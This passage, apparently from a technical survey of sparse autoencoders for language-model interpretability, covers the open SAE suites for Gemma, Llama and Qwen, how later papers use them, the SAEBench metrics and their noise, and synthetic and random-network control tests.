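The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues said they knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

Gemma Scope 2 came nine months after the same group had said it would deprioritize fundamental SAE research. The paper's six authors had all signed that announcement, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs but promised to keep them as a tool. McDougall's team gave demand for the tool as its reason for the new release, citing "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study models' behavior and trace their circuits. The team was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures." The first Gemma Scope paper had listed possible improvements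 to SAEs among its open problems, and the second has no such list. Releasing SAEs as a tool is compatible with deprioritizing fundamental research on them, but a large free suite also encourages the investment that the group had suspected was excessive.

### The Llama and Qwen suites

A team led from Fudan University published *Llama Scope* in October 2024 to reduce redundant training and give researchers a "common language." *Llama Scope* lists 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, covering 32 layers, four positions and two widths (32K and 128K). That total includes 64 transcoders, so 192 are SAEs in the strict sense. The team trained them with TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU before release by replacing the fixed quota of k active latents with a threshold set so that k fire on average.

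Delisle and Tan later measured these SAEs on text from Wikipedia. At layer 6, the 32K version left 40% of the variance unexplained with an L0 of 31, and the 128K version left 33% unexplained with an L0 of 35. The larger SAE did modestly better with four times as many latents, but part of the improvement may come from its higher L0.

Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models appeared within about a month of each other in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, six of them base models. It contains 544 SAEs in 14 groups, with two SAEs for each layer of each model, all on the residual stream. The Qwen Team presents the SAEs as tools for developing models as well as studying them. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and switching off a latent for Chinese text fixed the problem.

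Another group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. The group used public training text, which makes the work easier to reproduce, and promised to release the weights in the following months.

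| Suite | Published | Models | SAE sites | Widths | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual, attention, MLP | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
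| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Residual | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 64K | JumpReLU |

### Adoption by citation

He and colleagues explain in one sentence, citing the Gemma Scope paper, that they chose JumpReLU because earlier work had shown it to be "a slight Pareto improvement over other approaches" (no worse at any level of sparsity and better at some) and because Gemma Scope had performed well in practice. They report no comparison of JumpReLU with TopK or any other design on Qwen3.

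The Gemma Scope paper and its successor make the same claim in the same words. Both rely on the original JumpReLU study, which found a mild improvement on one model, Gemma 2 9B. Nearly two years later, that result became the reason for using JumpReLU on another company's models.

The inherited activation function probably does little harm, since JumpReLU and TopK perform similarly in most comparisons. Other details are riskier to copy. He and colleagues train their thresholds with the same window width as Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope chose that width for scaled activations, but He and colleagues mention no scaling in their training details. Their "attention output" is also a different vector from Gemma Scope's, because they record it after the attention layer's final matrix multiplication and Gemma Scope records it before.

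They also don't mention filtering out extreme activations. The Qwen Team filtered them out for its own suite and found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. If He's team kept them, they could account for part of the high explained variance the team reports, and for its finding that L0 hardly affected explained variance.

The Qwen Team instead used TopK with OpenAI's auxiliary loss and kept the same coefficient. Two groups at one company chose different recipes for closely related models, and neither compares the recipes in its account of training.

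### Which SAEs later papers use

Download figures are a poor measure of uptake. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, doesn't track downloads of McDougall and colleagues' landing page for Gemma Scope 2, and the page contains no weights anyway. The choices researchers make in later papers are better evidence.

Researchers may choose a model because SAEs are already available for it. *Pando* (2026), which tested interpretability methods on 720 fine-tuned models, used Gemma 2 2B because the model allowed fast experiments and worked with Gemma Scope and existing circuit-tracing software.

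Later papers also reuse the layers that have a full series of widths. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Gemma Scope at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026) uses layer 12 of the 2B chat model and layer 20 of the 9B. Smith and colleagues also used layer 20 of the 9B chat model, but they chose it because their classifiers worked most reliably there. Results can depend heavily on the layer. In a SAEBench test of whether SAEs can help remove knowledge from a model, the SAEs at the last layer tested in each model scored near zero at every width.

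Many studies use 16K, the smallest width. In the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google generally recommends 64K or 256K latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60, but its sample code loads a 16K SAE with a small L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of whether descriptions of latents hold up across languages and rewordings, uses 16K SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20 at every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Gemma Scope 2 offers the recommended medium L0 at only four layers, so a study of every layer has few alternatives. The paper's result held when the researchers varied width and L0.

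SAE width can matter elsewhere. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains small adapters that help a model describe its own latents, and the best adapter design for 16K SAEs on Gemma 2 9B differed from the best for 128K SAEs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to search and compare texts. Widening the SAE improved search more than using a larger language model did.

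Researchers also apply base-model SAEs to chat models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) does this at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, citing the transfer result from Gemma Scope. The researchers confirmed that the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions, but base SAEs had already looked best on that measure. Smith's team found that training or fine-tuning SAEs on real conversations made them better at detecting harmful requests, so the base SAEs had evidently missed something relevant to chat. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of its SAEs fine-tuned for chat, which should make this practice less common.

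Software libraries also spread defaults, and they can introduce errors. Before either Qwen suite existed, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its own SAEs on two Qwen3 models. It kept the default settings of the sparsify library and used TopK with 192 active latents, about two to four times as many as in Qwen-Scope. The study of sparse feature interventions found that a version of the SAELens library did not automatically apply Llama Scope's thresholds and activation scaling, without which the latents' activations were meaningless.

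### Findings from one model family

Researchers in general seem to prefer other models to Gemma. *Modelpedia* (2026) analyzed papers from ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and reported that most of their findings about language models concerned the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. The SAE studies described here are not a random sample, but Gemma's prominence among them probably reflects the availability of SAEs for it more than its general popularity.

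Some conclusions therefore rest on a few models and layers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) studies latents that contribute to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. It covers four layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and warns that larger models may behave differently. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question for all of mechanistic interpretability.

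The replications so far are encouraging but few. The study of latent descriptions found the same qualitative pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope as in Gemma 3. The adapter study began with Llama, and its results broadly held on Gemma 2 9B. The text-analysis methods in *Interpretable Embeddings*, developed with an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, did notably worse with Gemma Scope. But the Gemma model was also far smaller and had no chat training, so the drop can't be attributed to the model family.

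Large models have been the hardest to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, names the two Gemma Scope suites as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. Qwen-Scope now includes three models of that size, so the two families can be compared on the residual stream. Delisle and Tan note that the Qwen Team did not publish the threshold above which it discarded large activations, so an exact comparison will need more detail from the team.

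## Evaluation metrics and SAEBench

Every metric of SAE quality is a proxy that measures something researchers expect to accompany good latents, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to check the latents against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were unsure that such a list exists.

### Loss recovered

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, the average number of active latents per input. More active latents almost always improve reconstruction, so a single score isn't enough to compare designs. They train each design at several sparsity levels and prefer the one with the higher curve.

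Explained variance can go on the vertical axis, but it counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. It takes three runs on the same text, each of which gives an average next-token loss:

- H, with the model's original activations
- H_SAE, with the SAE's reconstructions in their place
- H₀, with zeros in their place

The score is

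loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE)/(H₀ − H).

Suppose H is 2.5, H₀ is 12.5 and H_SAE is 2.7. The score is 9.8/10 = 0.98, even though the extra loss of 0.2 typically lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by 18%. The score is high mainly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Some researchers replace them with their average instead, which raises it less. If that gave a loss of 6.5, the same SAE would score 3.8/4 = 0.95. *SAEBench* uses zeros, while Aleksandar Makelov's group argued for the average, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of score as interchangeable.

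### Automated interpretability

Cunningham's team scored a description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *SAEBench* uses an easier task, in which a language model only has to say whether a latent fires:

1. The procedure samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and records their activations on 2 million tokens.
2. For each latent, it collects the passages with the strongest activations and some others, chosen with a probability proportional to activation, and marks the tokens on which the latent fires.
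3. GPT-4o-mini reads these passages and writes a description of the latent.
4. A judge, also GPT-4o-mini, gets the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two are among the strongest, two come from the weighted sample, and ten are random.
5. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over latents.

If the latent does not activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, so a useless description can still score 0.71.

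The averaging in step 5 causes another problem because it counts each latent equally, whether it fires on every second token or once in a million. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few uninterpretable latents reconstruct the whole activation, while each of the others responds to one particular pair of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, an SAE with 65,536 latents could have 2,304 of these uninterpretable latents. If they score 0.1 and the rest score 0.9, the average is 0.87, even though almost all the latents that fire on a given token are uninterpretable. An average weighted by firing frequency is only 0.10.

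An SAE like this would be easy to spot because its L0 would be in the thousands, but milder cases are harder to notice. Smith's team compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using a third scoring method. Their judge estimated how strongly a latent fires on each passage, and the score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true strengths. Unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. When the team weighted latents by frequency, nearly all designs became less interpretable as L0 rose. The exception was a JumpReLU SAE with an added penalty on frequent latents, which became more interpretable beyond a certain L0, and the team couldn't explain why.

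The team recommends plotting both the weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting by frequency also has a risk, because frequent latents may represent something real that people haven't yet learned to describe. *SAEBench* reports the unweighted average.

### The other six metrics

*SAEBench* combines these two metrics with six others. It reports loss recovered, its core reconstruction score, together with L0. After a one-time setup, the suite takes less than two hours per SAE on one consumer graphics card.

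Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. It uses labeled text from five datasets for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a piece of code is in Python. For each task, it averages each latent's activation over each text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. A high score at k = 1 means that single latents match human labels.

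For absorption, in which specific latents take over cases from a general one, the suite adapts the first-letter test. The input is every token in the vocabulary that consists of English letters. A linear probe gives the direction for each letter, and sparse probing finds the main latents for it. If M is the amount that these main latents contribute along the probe's direction and A is the amount that other latents contribute, the absorption score for a token is

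A/(A + M).

Suppose the activation extends 10 units along the "starts with S" direction, and the main latents supply 6 of those units while other latents supply 3. The absorption score for that token is 3/(6 + 3) = 0.33. It would be zero if the main latents supplied all 10. SAEBench averages this score over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so a high reported score means little absorption.

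Unlike the original rate, this version works at every layer and catches partial absorption. It is also much less strict, because the default settings impose no minimum similarity, so any latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts towards A. Its numbers can't be compared with the original ones.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. One version trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The procedure then finds the n latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

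(accuracy after removal − accuracy before)/(accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.4. A high score means a few latents hold most of the information about gender and little about profession.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It trains one probe per class, sets the n most relevant latents for one class to zero, and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. The published formula has the opposite sign. If zeroing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 3, the score is 0.12. A high score means different classes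 depend on different latents.

RAVEL, developed by Jing Huang and others, tests whether one fact about an entity can be edited without changing others. The inputs are prompts about cities and Nobel laureates that the model completes well. The procedure copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The final score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A high score means that different attributes of an entity occupy separate latents. A method with far more trainable parameters reached 0.87, which serves as a ceiling. The procedure uses 7,000 examples to learn which latents to copy, so a good score shows that suitable latents exist, but a researcher without labels might still not find them.

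The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The procedure selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. It tries 16 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, provided that the model still correctly answers more than 99% of the questions it previously got right on unrelated subjects such as geography. A high score means that accuracy fell on the biology questions with few side effects. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the available question sets for it to be used in this test.

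### How the ranking of designs changed

Karvonen's team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0. They used widths of 4K, 16K and 65K, six L0 targets from 20 to 640, and one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, with the data in the same order, which allowed a matched comparison that the papers introducing these designs had lacked.

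For SAEs with 65K latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly closed, but P-annealing and ReLU still scored lower than the rest.

The ranking differed on other metrics. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. P-annealing did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU ranked last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but at an L0 above 200 it was the best design for detecting a concept from a single latent.

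Besides having weaker reconstruction, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage at an L0 above 200, and they had no lead on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen's team suspects that the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts too poorly for a test based on them to work. If so, some of these metrics can't be used to compare SAEs on small models.

The best width also depended on the metric. Going from 4K to 65K latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs and generally rose for Matryoshka. SCR removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. This could lower the scores of wide SAEs, but for most designs SCR still fell with width when more latents were removed. SAEBench attributes the drop to splitting and absorption. Short training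 may also contribute, since the widest SAEs need more tokens to converge but were trained on no more than the narrowest.

No single L0 was best for every metric. Low values often improved interpretability, but TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0 values above 400, far outside the usual range. SAEBench suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### How much of a score is noise

*SAEBench* scores depend partly on random choices, such as which latents the procedure samples and how it trains its probes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this by running six of the suite's evaluations five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The factor is 2.78 × √2, where 2.78 allows for having only five runs.)

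| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP is even less reliable with 20 latents removed, the setting *SAEBench* uses for its main results. The average score was 0.045 and the standard deviation was 0.016, so two scores would need to differ by about 0.063 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the average score.

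These figures cover only repeated evaluation of one SAE, and retraining adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared 34 scores. Differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven, four of which were basic measures such as explained variance and the share of live latents. On SCR with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across four SAEs that differed in design or L0, but only 0.08 across the more similar Matryoshka variants.

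A metric can give repeatable scores and still fail to measure how good an SAE is. Chanin checked three of the metrics on 35 SAEs trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, where the true features are known. Sparse probing for a single feature had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the quality of the learned directions when it used four latents, and 0.49 when it used 16. TPP had essentially no correlation with that quality when 10 latents were removed. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500, which means better SAEs tended to score lower when 500 were removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR scored a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

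On Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP both fell during training when the procedure removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR with 10 latents also fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics. The evidence against TPP is strong at every setting. The evidence against SCR is weaker when few latents are removed, because its correlation of 0.65 is similar to sparse probing's. But that correlation dropped to −0.10 on another version of the artificial data, although that version had only five trained SAEs. SCR also places a perfect SAE in the middle of the ranking, which makes it a poor target for improvement.

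This narrows Matryoshka's lead but does not eliminate it. Two of its five wins were on SCR and TPP. The other three were on RAVEL and sparse probing, which did better in the audit, and on absorption. Chanin had helped build the absorption metric for *SAEBench* and left it out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure.

The suite has since gained a better version of sparse probing, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation. With one latent, its smallest reliable difference is 0.004, about a ninth of the original's. Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics beyond basic reconstruction, but it still could not consistently identify the best of the four Matryoshka variants at every k.

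### Whether interpretable SAEs are more useful

Some metrics also don't test the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that latents fired as before but wrote in the wrong directions. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL, which edits the model's activations, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with directions close to random can nearly match trained ones, so learned directions may matter little to some scores.

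A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a latent is useful for steering. Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change what the model writes. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between interpretability and steering on 90 SAEs with 16K latents each. The SAEs covered five designs, six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, and three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-2.5-3B).

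The interpretability score comes from *SAEBench* and the steering score from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models. For each SAE, 100 latents were used to steer the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

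The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This coefficient is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this link may come from differences in sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 in the group with an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 in the group with an L0 of about 520, though with 15 SAEs in each group, the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship.

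The team then steered only with latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled or more. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.13 to 0.33, which is still low on a scale with a maximum of 2. The correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang's team concludes that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the latents that steer best.

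The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the interpretability score still measured the SAE as a whole, while the new steering score measured a small selection of its latents. An average over 1,000 latents may be a poor guide to a few unusual ones, even if those few are highly interpretable. The confidence intervals before and after selection also overlap. There is stronger support for the practical finding that choosing an SAE by its interpretability score is a weak way to get one that steers well.

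### What the suite standardized

So far, the field has agreed more on how to report results than on how to measure quality. Researchers can run the same code on any SAE and show how it does on many tests. This is an improvement, since Matryoshka SAEs would have looked worse than their predecessors on reconstruction alone. Reporting is still not fully uniform, as *SAEBench* presents SCR and TPP with 20 latents removed, while the audit treats 10 as the standard setting.

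A measure of quality would also have to rank SAEs, but the best design, width and L0 depend on which score is used. Karvonen's team declined to combine the scores into one number because any weights would be arbitrary. Separate scores suit a researcher who knows which task matters, but they give designers no common target.

The suite's most precise scores are for reconstruction, which it was not built to promote. In the audit, SAEs differed in squared error and explained variance by about 14 times the noise within a training run, compared with five to seven times for sae-probes and about twice for automated interpretability. Small improvements are therefore still easiest to detect with reconstruction metrics, although *Sparse but Wrong* found that these metrics can favor latents that mix features over the correct ones.

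## Tests with known answers and random controls

Researchers can check whether an SAE's scores are meaningful in two ways without knowing a language model's true features. They can train SAEs on data with known features and count how many the SAEs find. They can also run the usual tests on a control that cannot have learned the model's features, such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights. If the control scores as well as a normal SAE, a high score is no evidence that the SAE found something the model had learned.

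### Small artificial datasets

For its 2022 interim report, Lee Sharkey's group made artificial data from 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, building each sample from about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. For each true feature, the group found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities across features. This average, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), is 1 if every feature has a decoder direction that matches it exactly.

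Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. With enough latents and a suitable L1 penalty, standard SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. The method can therefore work when its assumptions hold, at least in an easy case. The dataset has only two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension.

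### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) chose a setting between artificial data and ordinary language. They used two eight-layer transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training text contains only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board position from the activations of both models.

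The position therefore supplies a list of features that the models evidently represent. For chess, the list has 64 × 12 = 768 entries, one for each square and type of piece, such as a white knight on f3. The team scored SAEs against this list in two ways:

- For coverage, they found the single latent that best detects each entry and averaged the F1 scores of these latents.
- For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some entry. On 1,000 other games, they marked an entry as present whenever one of its latents fired, and calculated an F1 score for the whole board.

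Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of the positions with a white knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so the best F1 score for coverage is 0.5. Together they fire on every such position, so reconstruction is perfect for this entry.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
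|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but seldom with one latent for each combination of piece and square. They scored far below the probes, so their precise latents did not capture some of the information that the models represent. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than SAEs with 4,096 on coverage and reconstruction, but no better on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered.

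The random control failed almost completely at reconstructing the board position, because the position depends on the whole history of the game and a network with random weights has not learned to work it out. This is strong evidence that the SAEs found something the models had learned. But the test covers only properties that the researchers listed, so a latent for an unlisted concept earns no credit. Success on two board games also does not guarantee success on language, where nobody can write such a list.

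### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger artificial dataset for *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active in each sample, and a few features are far more common than the rest. The features are also related in ways that cause absorption and hedging. The dataset groups 10,880 of them into 128 family trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and siblings never appear together. For example, "golden retriever" would appear only with "dog", which would never appear with "bird". The generator also adds weaker correlations between features throughout the dataset.

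No design solved the benchmark. The best, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect the feature it matched most closely. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but fire more often when those features were absent, a tradeoff that also appears in language models.

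Varying the dataset's number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 also changed how crowded the features were. Crowding made reconstruction worse for most designs, but matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed crowded data better, which showed that they were exploiting the overlap between features. Without the true features to compare against, their better reconstruction would have looked like an improvement.

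*SynthSAEBench* builds every activation as a sum of feature directions, so it assumes the superposition hypothesis, while a language model may represent some concepts in another way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limitation and call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because a design that fails where the hypothesis holds is unlikely to work where it might not. Such a failure can't be blamed on the hypothesis being wrong, though even a perfect score would be only weak evidence that a design works on language models.

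They go further and conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAE designs, "not in the representation hypothesis". The benchmark can't support the second half of that claim, because SAEs could be poorly designed and language models could still violate the hypothesis. Garriga-Alonso takes the second possibility seriously in a blog post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, and suggests that SAEs might start to work once researchers have a better account of how models represent concepts.

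Part of the shortfall is also deliberate. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Narrow SAEs hedge, so they could not score perfectly even with ideal training.

### A harder test with 3,200 features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features. They gave their SAEs as many latents as features, so the ratio of latents to dimensions was 32, as in their SAEs for language models. The features appeared independently of each other, with an average of 20 per sample, and the team also set the SAEs' L0 to 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

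When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, explained variance was about 71%. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka did no better, but TopK recovered 43%.

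Crowding the features into 100 dimensions makes this test hard. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of any other feature, nearly half the strength of a typical active one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, even 160 active features with random directions would produce interference of only about 0.26. TopK's 99.9% shows that the features are still recoverable, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs failed.

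Korznikov's team found a similar pattern on *SynthSAEBench*. With k = 20, TopK had an MMCS of 0.64, while the other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.44. Matryoshka scored lowest, although it had matched the true features best in the paper that introduced the benchmark. That paper did not test TopK, and it used a different measure, which pairs each latent with one feature and ignores unpaired features.

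The other designs may also have done poorly because of how they were trained. On language models, BatchTopK reconstructs activations slightly better than TopK, but in this rerun its explained variance at k = 20 was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for TopK. A reversal that large suggests that the training settings suited TopK better.

A different selection rule raised the share of features found on the same data from 9% to 43%, so the 9% is not a general estimate of how many features SAEs find. The experiment still shows that an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with almost no correct directions. Korznikov's team regards TopK's success as an artifact of the simple data, because TopK SAEs had no such advantage over random controls on real activations.

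### Randomly initialized transformers

An early random control dates from 2023, when Bricken's team scrambled the weights of a one-layer transformer and found many latents that fired on only one token. Heap and colleagues extended this kind of control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
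- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a version that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, but had random weights elsewhere
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word got a different vector every time

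A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and judged whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in a passage. Its judgments were near chance for the version with noisy embeddings, while scores for the other four were often similar to one another. The trained model's lead was clearer among the smallest models and narrowed as models grew. The trained and random models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noisy version.

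Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately inadequate SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. Reconstruction was much worse, but the interpretability scores stayed about the same.

Random networks can produce interpretable latents because they preserve much of the structure of their input. If an input x is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

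Wx = (WD)z.

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. In a transformer, even random embeddings give each token its own fixed vector, so an SAE at a later layer can still find a direction for "tasks" or "papers". Fresh noise destroys the link between a token and its vector, which explains why only the noisy version failed.

Nonlinear layers can even add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed data through small random MLPs and trained SAEs on the outputs. Dense Gaussian noise, which has no features, became almost as easy to represent sparsely as data built from features. They left open whether preserving or amplifying sparse structure matters more in the transformers.

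The latents from the random and trained models differed. In the examples that Heap and colleagues print, every latent from a random model fires most strongly on one token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", while a latent from the trained model responds to words in phrases about economic development. Descriptions can make the random models' latents sound more abstract than they are. For example, the description of the latent for "tasks" begins with nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished".

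The team measured this by calculating the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires on a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model and stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had many latents that were both spread over several tokens and easy to describe. Latents from the noisy version had the highest entropy but made no sense, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality.

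The study therefore shows that an average interpretability score can't establish that features were learned. Heap and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. The board-game results show how much the choice of target matters. A random network can pass when the target is a description such as "fires on the word 'papers'", which only requires the model to tell tokens apart. The random network failed on chessboard positions, which a model has to compute.

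### SAEs with frozen random parts

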